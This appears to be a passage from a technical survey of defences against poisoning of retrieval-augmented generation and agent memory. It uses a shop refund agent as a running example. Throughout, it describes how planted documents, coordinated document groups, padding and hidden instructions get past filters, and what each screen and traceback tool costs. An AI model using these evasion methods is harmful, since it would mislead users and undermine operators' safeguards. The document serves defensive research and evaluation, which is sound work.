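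Checking the shared source therefore helps more than adding reports. Suppose a call to the shop's management takes one extra day and reduces the chance of an undetected upstream compromise from 2% to 0.2%. With three reports and a loss of 2,000 from poisoning, the expected loss falls from 48 to 13.

A waiting period can also help against a compromised upstream source, but only if someone is likely to notice the problem in the meantime. Suppose there is a 20% chance each day that someone spots and rejects a planted change. Waiting three days after the second report then roughly halves the risk, from 3.0% to 1.5%. If the loss from poisoning is 2,000, the expected loss with this wait is 37.5, which is lower than with a third report required. If the loss from poisoning is 200, waiting is not quite worth the delay.

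More frequent reports reduce both errors. In *Characterizing Information Accuracy in Timeliness-Based Gossip Networks*, Tekez, Bastopcu and Gezici (2026) analysed a network without attackers in which computers receive updates from a source and share them with one another. Accuracy improved far more when the source sent updates more often than when the computers exchanged them more often. In the refund example, if reports arrived every day instead of every two days, the best choice at a poisoning cost of 200 would become three reports. The average delay would fall from four days to three, and the risk from 3.0% to 2.1%.

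The example depends most on the sources being named in advance. If the agent accepted reports from any three of 50 websites, and the attacker controlled each with probability 0.1, the attacker would control at least three of them, enough to meet the threshold, 89% of the time.

The delay also varies widely around its average. If reports arrive at random, three of them take more than a week to arrive about 32% of the time. An operator who cannot tolerate a week of wrong refunds should look at the slow cases as well as the average.

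### When moving the threshold changes nothing

A threshold can control the balance between the two errors only if some claims score close to it. Kumar and Sahaym compared three ways of setting the threshold across 26 combinations of document collection and attack. The first blocked documents at a probability of 50%, the second used the cost rule, and the third used the cost rule but also adjusted for trust in the source. In 12 of the 26 combinations, all three made the same decision about every document. Five of these 12 used a harm ratio of 1, which makes the cost rule identical to the 50% rule. In the other seven, the scores were too far from the thresholds for the choice to matter.

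Where scores were more spread out, the cost rule helped. It cut the expected harm per 1,000 queries from 4,195 units to 2,585 in a test with legal contracts, and from 1,600 to 900 in one with medical texts. It cut the harm much further when applied to the scores of two other filters, but only by blocking so many genuine documents that Kumar and Sahaym would not call the result a detector.

A threshold can also stop working after a small change in the attack. In another test, Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical documents with shuffled words until they were as long as genuine ones. Their scorer still scored a random planted document higher than a random genuine one 95% of the time. But 98.6% of the planted documents now fell below the existing threshold, so the filter missed them. A threshold set to block 5% of genuine documents would have missed only 32.1% of the planted ones.

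Operators should set a threshold by the share of genuine claims it blocks, and measure that share again regularly, because a fixed score such as 0.5 has no stable meaning. This works only while the scores still separate planted documents from genuine ones. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both features that distinguished the planted medical documents, the ranking was no better than chance, so no threshold could separate the two.

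Sunil and colleagues saw an extreme version of this problem in January 2026, when they tested a defence for an agent that answers questions about health records. The defence gave each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1, based on checks such as whether the generated code was safe and relevant to the question. Scores declined as memories aged, and the agent ignored memories whose scores fell too low. In each of the two runs, a single language model served as both the agent and its guard.

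| Model | Candidates | Accepted | Scores of accepted | Scores of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 0 | none | 0 to 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 151 | 82 | all 1.0 | 0.28 to 0.40 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence behaved as if its threshold were far too strict, rejecting every attack but also every useful memory. With Gemini, it behaved as if the threshold were far too lenient. Of the 82 memories it accepted, 54 were planted, a false-promotion rate of 66%. All 54 contained the phrase "Knowledge:", which was on the study's list of warning signs.

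The threshold setting did not cause this difference. No candidate in either run scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so any threshold in that range would have produced the same decisions. Sunil and colleagues mention plans to test a range of thresholds but report only these two runs, which show the two extremes but not whether a good setting exists between them.

The decline with age made no difference either, because every accepted memory still had the maximum score. Even when the decline works as intended, a 30-day refund rule that has been correct for two years loses trust every month, while a forgery from yesterday has lost almost none. A designer can avoid this by restoring a memory's trust whenever someone confirms that it is still correct.

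Stricter settings may also fail against coordinated attacks. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) tested a defence that looks for groups of new documents that a search would return together. At every setting that flagged up to 10% of legitimate uploads, a coordinated group of planted documents took an average of 4.5 of the top ten search results, so accepting more false alarms within this practical range brought no benefit. The attack stopped only when the defence flagged every legitimate group of documents on a shared topic.

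### What strict rules do to true updates

Singh found that Nous, the memory system that limits a claim's reliability according to its channel, resisted a flood of false claims from a channel with a low limit. But the same rule lowered average accuracy from 100% to 54% when a true correction came through a channel with a limit of 0.3. Accuracy fell to 21% in tests with many conflicting false statements and to 88% in tests with few.

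When there are only two or three possible values, Nous treats a report limited to 0.3 as evidence against the value it gives. Part of the loss may therefore come from true corrections that lowered Nous's belief in the correct value. A design that ignored such reports would still fail to adopt the correction.

The number of genuine updates that a low limit on email blocks therefore depends on how those updates normally arrive. It will block almost none if the shop always announces new terms in a signed policy file, but most if managers announce them by email. In that case, giving management a trusted channel is better than raising the limit for everyone who can send an email. Singh's tests were synthetic, so the size of the loss in a real system is unknown.

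*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) included a control that refuses every new memory. It blocked every attack, but the agents correctly answered only 2.2% of questions that depended on a genuine update.

The researchers' main comparison covers 1,227 hand-checked attacks and ten language models. If a defence had an adjustable threshold, they set it to keep about 85% of genuine memories in a separate sample. Without a defence, the planted memory changed the agents' answers in 62.6% of tests.

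| Defence | All attacks | A single false record | Several records that mislead together | A record that takes effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Check for contradictions with trusted memory | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language-model judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Trust score adapted from Sunil and colleagues | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |

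The adapted trust score did much better here than the original did with Gemini, though the attacks and other details also differed. All three defences were weaker when no single record revealed the harm. For example, an attacker might plant "the shop has two refund periods" in one message and "online orders use the longer one" in another. Each sentence looks harmless alone and could pass even a strict threshold.

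With each of these defences, the agents still answered 93 to 94% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 94.4% without one. But the answers to those questions were in the agents' original memory, which the contradiction check admitted without screening. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a defence would let in a genuine change.

The formula for the contradiction check suggests that it would often reject a genuine update. The check gives a new claim up to 0.45 for words it shares with a trusted memory, 0.35 if the two contain different web addresses, email addresses or similar details, and 0.20 for words such as "update" or "replace". It rejects the claim if the total exceeds 0.58. A genuine notice that a service has moved to a new web address scores 0.55 before shared words are counted, so a word overlap of 0.07 out of 1 is enough for rejection. A refund notice with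 no changed address would need an overlap above 0.84, but a short notice worded like the old rule could reach that.

### The cost on ordinary conversations

Most of what an agent reads contains no attack, so a small penalty per message could add up. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured four defences on ordinary conversations, with the same agent model and memory system throughout. Bhowmik ran each condition three times, with 750 conversation turns and 255 questions per run.

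| Defence | Legitimate items blocked | Change in accuracy (95% interval) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for known attack phrases | 0% of turns | +0.7 points (includes zero) | 0% |
| Accept only text from the user | 0% of turns | +0.8 points (includes zero) | 0% |
| Ask a model whether each turn is suspicious | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 points (+0.4 to +9.1) | 1.5% |
| Ask a model whether to trust each retrieved memory | 2.2% of retrieved memories | +0.6 points (−2.6 to +3.8) | 3.0% |

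Using all four defences together added 4.5% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but losses of one or two points would have been hard to detect. Bhowmik does not count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit because blocking a turn changes which memories the agent extracts from later turns, and differences between stored memories can shift the results by several points. In one conversation, accuracy changed by nine points under a defence that had blocked nothing.

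The source check could not have blocked anything, because the software treated every turn in these conversations as coming from the user. The lack of a downside in this test is therefore not evidence of how the check would affect an agent that reads emails and web pages.

Accuracy also did not show how often the memory filter made mistakes. The filter withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions. In an audit of 50 withheld memories, only two had content that justified withholding them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of these cases. The filter judged each memory without the question or the memory's source conversation, and repeated the judgment every time the agent retrieved that memory. It was therefore likely to reject the same memory wrongly again.

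Such losses are easy to mismeasure. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study attributed a 4.4-point loss to the memory filter, but the protected agent also used a different language model from the unprotected one. The change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points.

These losses probably wouldn't stay small for a refund rule that changes. The conversations come from LoCoMo, a standard test of long-term memory. Singh found that a memory that always keeps the latest value does as well there as one that weighs the evidence, probably because LoCoMo rarely contains conflicting claims that differ in reliability.

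### Measuring both errors at once

Published experiments that vary a threshold and measure both stale and poisoned knowledge appear to be rare. The closest is *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (Zang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which varied how much an agent stores and measured both its usefulness and its exposure to attack. Usefulness is the share of questions the agent answers correctly when it is not under attack. This does not measure staleness, because the useful information was new and did not replace an older fact.

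The researchers split useful and planted conversations into small units. The agent's own language model ranked the units in each conversation by how useful they seemed, and the agent stored a chosen share from the top of each ranking. The researchers repeated this with 11 language models, two question sets and two types of attack.

When the agent stored less than 30% of the units, it answered at most 15 to 20% of questions correctly, and almost no attacks succeeded. When it stored 30 to 50%, it answered 20 to 42% of questions correctly, and the attack success rate generally stayed below 10%. Above 50%, accuracy kept rising, but the attack success rate rose sharply, reaching 37 to 64% when the agent stored everything. These figures are medians across the models.

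An operator cannot simply copy the 50% figure, because the risk began to rise at a lower share when conversations were longer. Which units the agent stored first also mattered. In a test with one model, storing the half ranked most useful gave 43 to 47% correct answers and an attack success rate of 2 to 8%. Storing the earliest half gave 33% correct answers and an attack success rate of 27%. Better ranking improved both results, which no change to the threshold could have done.

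Zang and colleagues also varied how many stored memories an agent retrieves for each question. This number is a threshold too, because a memory ranked below the cut-off cannot affect the answer. The table shows the results for Mem0 with its built-in handling of conflicting memories switched off.

| Memories retrieved | Correct without an attack | Correct during an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
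| 1 | 28.7% | 24.6% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| 5 | 53.3% | 21.3% | 32.6% |
| 7 | 58.6% | 19.4% | 36.1% |

Retrieving more memories improves answers when there is no attack but makes attacks more likely to succeed, so the best number to retrieve depends on how common attacks are. If one question in ten concerns a poisoned subject, retrieving seven memories instead of one would add about 26 correct answers and three successful attacks per 100 questions. That is worthwhile if a successful attack does less than about eight times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

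Turning on each system's own conflict handling gave a better tradeoff. Across the four memory systems tested, it lowered attack success by 11 to 25 percentage points, while accuracy without an attack changed by between −3.9 and +0.8 points.

None of these experiments measures how many days an agent takes to adopt a genuine change. An operator can measure this by replaying the shop's past announcements in their original order, with forged ones mixed in. At each threshold setting, the operator records how long each genuine change takes to become authoritative and what share of the forgeries also become authoritative.

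Such a test can detect large differences but not small ones. If the risks were those in the refund example, about 130 forgeries per setting would usually be enough to show that two reports are safer than one. Showing that three are safer than two would take about 5,000. A replay would also miss the risk from the shared source unless some of the forgeries came through it.

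## Screening unapproved documents when a question is asked

Replaying old announcements tests how the refund agent handles claims that the shop might promote. But customers also ask about things the shop doesn't control, such as how long a bank takes to show a card refund. The answers are on web pages that nobody at the shop has reviewed. There are too many of these pages to approve in advance, and an approved page could change the next day.

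An agent can use unapproved documents to answer one question without promoting them to authoritative knowledge. Screening determines which retrieved documents may influence the answer, and the result applies only to that answer. The agent must not save the answer as an established fact, because that would promote its claims with no check beyond the screening.

*Coverage Is Not Containment* showed that coordinated planted documents get past screening done earlier, when documents enter the index. Accepting documents only from vetted publishers would avoid this problem, but open channels usually have no way to verify who published a document. Screening at question time can at least compare the competing documents for a particular question.

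### Answering from each document separately

In ordinary RAG, the language model reads all the retrieved documents together, so one planted document can give it reasons to ignore the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduced RobustRAG to prevent this. The model answers the question from each document separately, and software combines the answers. A planted document can then corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

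For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a vote. Suppose a search returns ten pages about the bank, and an attacker's page replaces the lowest-ranked genuine one. Of the nine genuine pages, six give the answer as five days, two give ten days and one gives no answer. Five days leads by four votes, so one planted vote cannot change the result, whatever the page contains. With three planted pages, seven genuine ones remain. If those split five to two, the lead is three votes, and the attacker could force a tie. The result is safe only if the lead among the remaining genuine pages is larger than the number of planted pages.

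Xiang and colleagues call this kind of proof a certificate. It holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which testing against a list of known attacks cannot show.

Written answers are harder to combine, because "five days" and "within a working week" don't match as text. RobustRAG has two methods for this. One extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and has the model write the final answer using only the frequent ones. In the other, the model predicts each next word from each document separately, and the software adds up the probabilities, so no document can add more than 1 to a word's total.

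With one planted passage among ten, two small models had a certified accuracy (a guaranteed minimum) of 69 to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38% on questions with short written answers. Under the two attacks the researchers ran, accuracy on the short-answer questions was 51 to 72%. The attacks succeeded in 37 to 97% of cases without the defence and in at most 15% with it. With the defence, answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

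The protection depends on how many documents answer the question. In the short-answer tests, the software kept a keyword if it appeared in at least three answers or a fifth of them, whichever was fewer. With ten answers, a keyword had to appear in two. With five or fewer, one was enough, so a false keyword from a single planted document would reach the final step.

This may help explain a result in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), in which one planted document still succeeded against a defence modelled on RobustRAG for 43% of the targets from Natural Questions, 39% from HotpotQA and 20% from MS-MARCO. These question sets contain few documents that answer each question, so there are few genuine votes.

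Answering from each document separately also fails when a question needs facts from several documents, such as one page that names the bank behind a store card and another that gives the bank's refund times. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a set of such questions. Only 1% of attacks succeeded, but only 5% of the answers were correct. They used a strict voting rule and regard the result as one extreme of a trade-off between security and accuracy. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into parts and screening each part separately.

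If planted documents form the majority, they win the vote. Certified accuracy fell to zero with five planted passages out of ten. Xiang and colleagues don't think better software could fix this, because a person given only those ten passages could not pick out the true answer either.

### Using search rank to settle conflicts

Reducing documents to keywords discards most of what they contain. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the separate answers only to choose which documents the model should read in full:

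1. The model answers the question from each document alone. The software drops any document that yields "I don't know".
2. A smaller model estimates how likely each pair of answers is to conflict. Above 50%, the software treats the two documents as contradictory.
3. The software finds the largest set of documents that contains no contradiction. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
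4. The model writes the final answer from the full text of that set.

With 20 documents, step 3 means checking about a million combinations, which takes milliseconds.

In one test on questions about recent news, the researchers hid an instruction to the model in the lowest-ranked of ten documents. A small Llama model answered 13% of the questions correctly without a defence, 60% with RobustRAG and 68% with ReliabilityRAG. Without an attack, the same model's biographies scored 73 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 56 with RobustRAG, so keeping the full text helps most with longer answers.

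ReliabilityRAG also has a guarantee, but its conditions are demanding. It covers attackers who control at most a fifth of the documents, or just under half if the contradiction detector never makes a mistake. The chance of failure shrinks as the number of documents grows, but so does the rate at which the detector may wrongly report a conflict between two genuine documents. That rate must stay below 6.3% with eight genuine documents and below 1.3% with 40. The detector that Shen and colleagues used gets about 9% of cases wrong on a standard test. That figure covers several kinds of error, so it is not directly comparable, but it suggests that the guarantee may not apply to large searches.

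For searches that return 50 documents, the software draws 20 small samples, favouring higher-ranked documents, and compares the answers from the samples. This version still performed reasonably when the attacker controlled 40% of the documents, but those documents were in the lowest ranks. With the researchers' default weights, each time the software picks a document, there is less than a 4% chance that it picks one of the bottom 20. The result therefore shows the value of a ranking that the attacker can't influence, but it is weak evidence of how the software would perform if an attacker controlled nearly half of what the model reads.

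Whether a high rank is a good reason to trust a document depends on the search system. Web search engines have fought manipulation for two decades, although they still returned the planted phone numbers on hacked university pages. A company's own index usually ranks documents only by their similarity to the question. Planted documents often rank first in such an index, and preferring high-ranked documents then helps the attacker.

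When planted documents agree with one another and outnumber the genuine ones, they form the largest set without contradictions, so the software keeps them and discards the genuine ones. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented the contradiction check and tested it with five planted documents per question in searches that returned ten, well beyond the one-fifth limit. The check missed 79 to 100% of the planted documents, depending on the collection, and blocked 19 to 53% of the genuine ones.

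### Removing a cluster or keeping it

Planted documents often resemble one another because one program wrote them all. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts the retrieved documents into two groups by meaning and removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike. It also compares the documents' wording, which is meant to keep it from removing a group of genuine documents that includes a single planted one.

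In a later stage, the model generates information about the question without using the documents, compares this with the remaining documents and selects which to rely on. This stage provides most of the protection when the attacker plants only one document. With one mid-sized model and no defence, the PoisonedRAG attack had a success rate of 51% on Natural Questions and 68% on HotpotQA. Clustering alone lowered the rates to 40% and 54%, and both stages together lowered them to 11% and 13%.

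The model could answer 70% and 57% of these questions correctly without any documents, so it had knowledge to compare the documents with. It would have no such knowledge of a bank's new refund times. A model that gives its own knowledge more weight than the documents will also tend to reject genuine changes, which are the main reason to search.

Clustering can be easier when most of the documents are planted, provided that the planted ones are near-copies. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released clustering code on sets of five genuine and five planted documents, and it removed 99.6% of the planted ones and 12% of the genuine ones. But when the search returned only five documents, all five were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and the software left the model with no documents for 84. This would count as a success if measured by the number of documents removed.

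Attackers can also make their documents less distinctive. Padding planted medical documents with shuffled words raised the miss rate of a re-implemented version from 0% to 83%. The same version also blocked 66.5% of genuine financial documents, perhaps because company reports share much standard wording.

Munir and colleagues also cluster documents, but their software keeps the largest group and drops the others. This suits a search that returns 50 documents, of which at most five are planted. This filter and a check for documents that open with the question together cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA. If the planted documents were the largest group, the filter would keep them and remove the genuine ones. An operator choosing between the two designs therefore has to estimate how many documents an attacker can get into the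 results.

### Keeping the original text from the model that writes

All of these screens pass some text to the model that writes the answer, or to a model whose answers feed into it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cordon-MAS* that this is the underlying weakness, because a model can identify a document as suspicious and still follow it. When they told a model to look for contradictions and ignore doubtful information, the attack success rate fell only from 34% to 24%, even though its reasoning had identified contradictions. Kwon found the same with doubtful memories.

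Cordon-MAS divides the work among four agents. An extractor reads the documents and writes short factual claims, each with its source. For example, it reduces "Following an important rule change, this bank now takes 30 days" to a bank, a property and a number, which removes the persuasive framing. An auditor then compares the claims, a gate decides whether enough evidence remains to answer, and a writer composes the answer using only the approved claims.

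The auditor calculates a risk score for each claim:

risk = influence × (1 − support).

Influence measures how much the answer would change without the claim. Support is the share of other documents' claims about the same thing that agree with the claim. The auditor rejects a claim if its risk exceeds 0.65. The influence values below are invented.

| Claim | Influence | Support | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
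| One planted page says 30 days | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | Rejected |
| The bank's own new notice is the only page that says 3 days | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | Rejected |
| A planted page says 30 days, and four of nine other pages agree | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.50 | Approved |
| One page mentions a detail that hardly affects the answer | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | Approved |

A genuine update that has just appeared gets the same score as an isolated lie. If influence runs from 0 to 1, the auditor also can't reject any claim with support of 0.35 or more. An attacker therefore doesn't need a majority, because five planted pages out of ten give one another enough support to avoid rejection.

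With one planted document per question, attacks succeeded for 2.1% of questions across five collections when this defence was used, compared with 14.3% with RobustRAG and 27.5% with no defence. The planted documents came from Confundo, an attack that trains a language model to write text that still works after a system splits, reorders or paraphrases it. The results varied a lot between samples. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the success rate was 2% in one sample of questions and 26.5% in another.

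The defence was much weaker when planted documents supported each other. Claims from such groups got past the auditor 70% of the time, and 63% of these attacks got through the whole system. In another test, the researchers planted five documents per question, all presented as corrections of an earlier view. Even with an extra plausibility check on each claim, the attacks succeeded for 26% of questions on SciFact, compared with 62% without a defence. Yu and colleagues conclude that comparing documents with each other is not enough against such groups, and that the system needs outside evidence such as verified publishers.

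### The cost of strict isolation

With no attack, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions. The share fell to 40% on HotpotQA because the extractor reads each document separately and misses conclusions that depend on two of them. When the system answered, it was right 78 to 86% of the time. Overall, it answered about 49% of questions correctly, compared with about 53% for the undefended system.

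Yu and colleagues call the refusals a deliberate choice, because a refusal is never wrong. This is a good argument for medical advice, where the undefended system's confident errors could do serious harm. It is weaker for a shop, because customers would telephone instead if the system refused to answer two in every five questions.

Each question also takes three or four model calls in sequence, so answers cost 2.8 times as much and take 2.2 times as long. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) considers this overhead too high and lets the original text reach the models that write answers. It has models from several companies vote, to catch cases where a document misleads only one of them. Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes, and Kohli's judges often made the same ones. Nobody has yet tested either system on the attacks designed for the other.

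A compromise is to use strict isolation only where a wrong answer would do serious harm. The refund agent could answer a question about bank processing times from screened pages, but use isolation before repeating a phone number or payment instruction from the web.

### Clues in the test documents

Many published results for these screens look better than they should because the planted documents in the tests are easy to recognise. PoisonedRAG's released code starts every planted passage with the exact question the attacker is targeting, to help the search find the passage. A filter can catch these passages by looking for the question, without judging whether anything in them is true. Someone who plants false refund times on the web doesn't have to copy the question.

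Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted text that contained the question word for word. Five others had a different giveaway, such as repeated text or an unusual length. In one of these, every genuine passage had 100 words and the planted ones had 119 to 162, so a word count separated them almost perfectly. Two evaluations had neither the question in the planted text nor another giveaway, and the published material on the other six did not make clear whether they had either.

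To measure the effect, Kumar and Sahaym took PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions and deleted only the question at the start. The search still returned 93% of the edited passages. Kumar and Sahaym then tested several filters on both versions. The table shows each filter's miss rate, the share of planted documents it lets through. The figure in brackets is the false-positive rate, the share of genuine documents it blocks.

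| Filter | Question included | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only for the question | 0% (2.5%) | 88.2% (2.3%) |
| RAGuard | 19.1% (6.5%) | 76.3% (6.1%) |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0% (14.9%) | 7.0% (15.3%) |
| RAGDefender, another clustering filter | 4.5% (2.5%) | 17.2% (11.7%) |
| The researchers' own trained filter | 1.5% (1.0%) | 11.8% (1.4%) |

RAGuard looks for text that is unusually similar to the question, or in which one half is much more predictable than the other. Deleting the question from the planted passages quadrupled its miss rate, although the false claims were unchanged. The clustering filters were less affected because they rely on the similarity of the five planted passages to each other, which remains after the question is deleted.

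The researchers' own filter did well mainly because PoisonedRAG's passages are short. When the researchers rewrote the passages to resemble genuine ones in style and length, the filter's miss rate rose to 95%, and the search still returned 86% of the rewritten passages.

This filter relied on different clues in different collections. Deleting the question hardly changed its miss rate on medical texts but raised it by 42 percentage points on financial ones. Matching the length of genuine documents raised the miss rate by 98 points on medical texts but only one point on financial ones. A study that removed only one clue could therefore wrongly conclude that its filter was judging content when it was using the other clue.

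### Why a filter can rank well and decide badly

Researchers often summarise a filter's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows what share of planted documents the filter catches at each false-positive rate. AUROC equals the probability that a random planted document gets a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

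AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a filter's threshold is in the right place. Suppose three planted documents score 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and every genuine document scores below 0.10. The AUROC is 1, but a filter that blocks documents scoring above 0.5 blocks none of the planted ones. An operator has to choose one threshold before the attack arrives.

Kumar and Sahaym's own filter had learned that short documents were likely to be planted, so it treated the extra length of the padded medical documents as a sign that they were genuine. When the researchers retrained it without length information, its miss rate on documents padded with genuine sentences fell from 99% to 20%, and its AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.992.

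Changing the threshold can fix only part of such a failure. Setting it from the scores of genuine documents reduced the miss rate on padded medical documents from 98% to 75%, but raised the false positive rate by 1.5 percentage points.

A detector can also have a respectable AUROC but perform poorly at the false-positive rates that operators can accept. When the planted text did not include the question, RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. That is still well above chance, but at a false-positive rate of 5% RAGuard missed 80% of the planted documents. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate for the setting that the defence would use. SecureCollaRAG's evaluation gave one, but used only 50 target questions.

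Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge several limits to their study. It used one search model and four collections, with 40 test questions per collection. They wrote most of the planted text themselves from published templates, although the passages in the table came from PoisonedRAG. Most of the defences were re-implementations, and in an earlier draft a mistake in one of them made a published filter appear to block most genuine documents. The clues predicted which collections would make filters look good, but they predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 individual comparisons, each involving one filter, one attack and one collection.

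The study also offers no working defence. An attacker who knew how the researchers' filter worked got 98% of planted documents past it. None of the tests included genuine corrections, so they don't show whether any filter can tell a correction from a lie written in the same form.

### Most blocked documents may be genuine

When planted documents are rare, even an accurate filter blocks more genuine documents than planted ones. Suppose the refund agent answers 10,000 questions in a month and retrieves ten documents for each. Of these 100,000 documents, 0.1% are planted. The filter blocks 90% of the planted documents and 5% of the genuine ones.

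| | Documents | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 90 |
| Genuine | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 blocked documents (1.8%) are planted. For half of them to be planted, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because even if the filter caught every planted document, only 2% of the documents it blocked would be planted.

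If an operator sent every blocked document to a reviewer, the reviewer would therefore have to look through about 56 for each planted one. Lowering the trust score of every source with a blocked document would mostly punish honest publishers.

If the filter's mistakes are independent, about 40% of ordinary questions lose at least one genuine document out of ten. For a single answer, this does no harm when the other nine contain the same information, but it matters a great deal if the missing document is the bank's new notice and the others give its old terms.

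Attackers also concentrate planted documents on the questions they choose. If one in ten documents for a targeted question is planted, two-thirds of the documents the filter blocks for that question are planted. A test with only targeted questions therefore makes the filter's alarms look far more reliable than they would be in daily use.

### What a credible test must report

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, found that studies rarely report protection and loss of usefulness on a common scale. Kumar and Sahaym propose six reporting rules, which cover most of the first three items below. The remaining items follow from the failures of the individual screens.

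1. **The planted text as the system received it.** The report should state how often this text contains the question, how its length compares with that of genuine documents, and how similar the planted documents are to one another.
2. **Results with each clue removed.** At least two such tests are necessary, because a different clue may matter in each collection. The altered documents must still carry the false claim, and the search must still return them. Otherwise the filter gets credit for an attack that had already failed.
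3. **Both error rates at the threshold in use.** The report should give the miss rate and the false-positive rate alongside AUROC, and compare filters at the same false-positive rate. It should also say how many different scores the filter produces, since a filter with only a few gives the operator little to adjust.
4. **The share of questions answered, and the share of all questions answered correctly.** Most studies count a refusal as a failed attack, so a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), six of seven configurations met the target for reducing attacks. Those that worked at the answering stage did so by refusing most questions, which cut accuracy on ordinary questions by 58 to 74 percentage points.
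5. **Results as the number of planted documents rises.** The test should continue until they are the majority, and include documents that deliberately support one another. Results for a single planted document say little about this case, as the tests of Cordon-MAS show.
6. **An attacker who knows the defence.** Each filter needs an attack designed for it, because documents written to fool one filter give only a minimum for how often others fail.
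7. **Genuine updates that contradict older documents.** The test must use questions that the system cannot answer without the update. The study of construction rules tried 20 questions about a genuine amendment, and the system answered 17 correctly with the amendment filtered out and 16 with it registered. With results that close, the test could not show what blocking an update costs.
8. **Time, expense and the number of questions.** No successful attacks in 50 independent attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of almost 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts without a success.

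## Withdrawing knowledge that proves false or out of date

Some false claims will get past every check, and some true ones will go out of date. Suppose the refund agent accepts a forged 60-day notice in March and a manager discovers the forgery in May. By then the agent has summarised the rule in its notes, copied it into a reply template and approved refunds on day 50. Deleting the notice does not correct the notes or the template, or reverse the refunds.

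The repair runs in the opposite direction to promotion:

1. Notice the problem, through a complaint, a failed check against the source or an expiry date.
2. Suspend the claim by moving it to quarantine, before anyone knows whether it is false.
3. Find where it came from.
4. Withdraw whatever the agent derived from it.
5. Adjust the trust given to its source.

Suspending a claim should take less evidence than promoting it, but an attacker could then disable a genuine rule by reporting it as false. PerMIT has a dispute panel to settle such reports. While the refund rule is suspended, the agent should pass refund questions to staff rather than automatically go back to the 30-day rule, which may also be out of date.

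### Finding the text behind a wrong answer

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, software that starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the five passages closest to the question. A language model then judges whether each passage encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct. The software removes the passages that do and searches again until it has five that do not.

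The researchers tested it on three attacks and three question sets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4 to 99.6% of passages correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of genuine passages and missing at most 3.2% of planted ones. Wrong answers can also come from the model's own training, so the operator then asks the question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, planted text was probably not the cause.

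The model checks whether a passage influenced an answer, not whether it is true. The method should therefore also find an old help page behind a stale answer, although the tests covered only planted text. But if someone dishonestly reports a correct answer of 60 days as wrong, the software will flag the genuine notice. The study assumes that users report honestly, so an operator should quarantine flagged passages until somebody has checked them.

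RAGForensics works much less well against attacks that make a system refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, found that it missed 54 to 87% of the planted texts in four such attacks on two question sets, because instructions in those texts misled the judging model. Their newer system, RAGOrigin, relies on scores instead:

1. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and has a language model answer from the first five, then the next five, and so on. It stops when half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. If only the first group produces it, ten texts remain to examine.
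2. It scores each of these texts on its similarity to the question, on how well a language model can predict the question from the text, and on how strongly the text leads that model to the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.
3. It sorts the texts into two clusters by average score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as planted.

In the main tests, with nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine texts and missed at most about 1% of planted ones. After the researchers deleted the texts it flagged, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time, whereas the four refusal attacks still succeeded 55 to 97% of the time after a clean-up with RAGForensics. Each trace took about two seconds on a server with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent. However, because RAGOrigin sorts texts into two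 clusters, it always labels some as planted, even when none are, so the operator has to establish separately that an attack took place.

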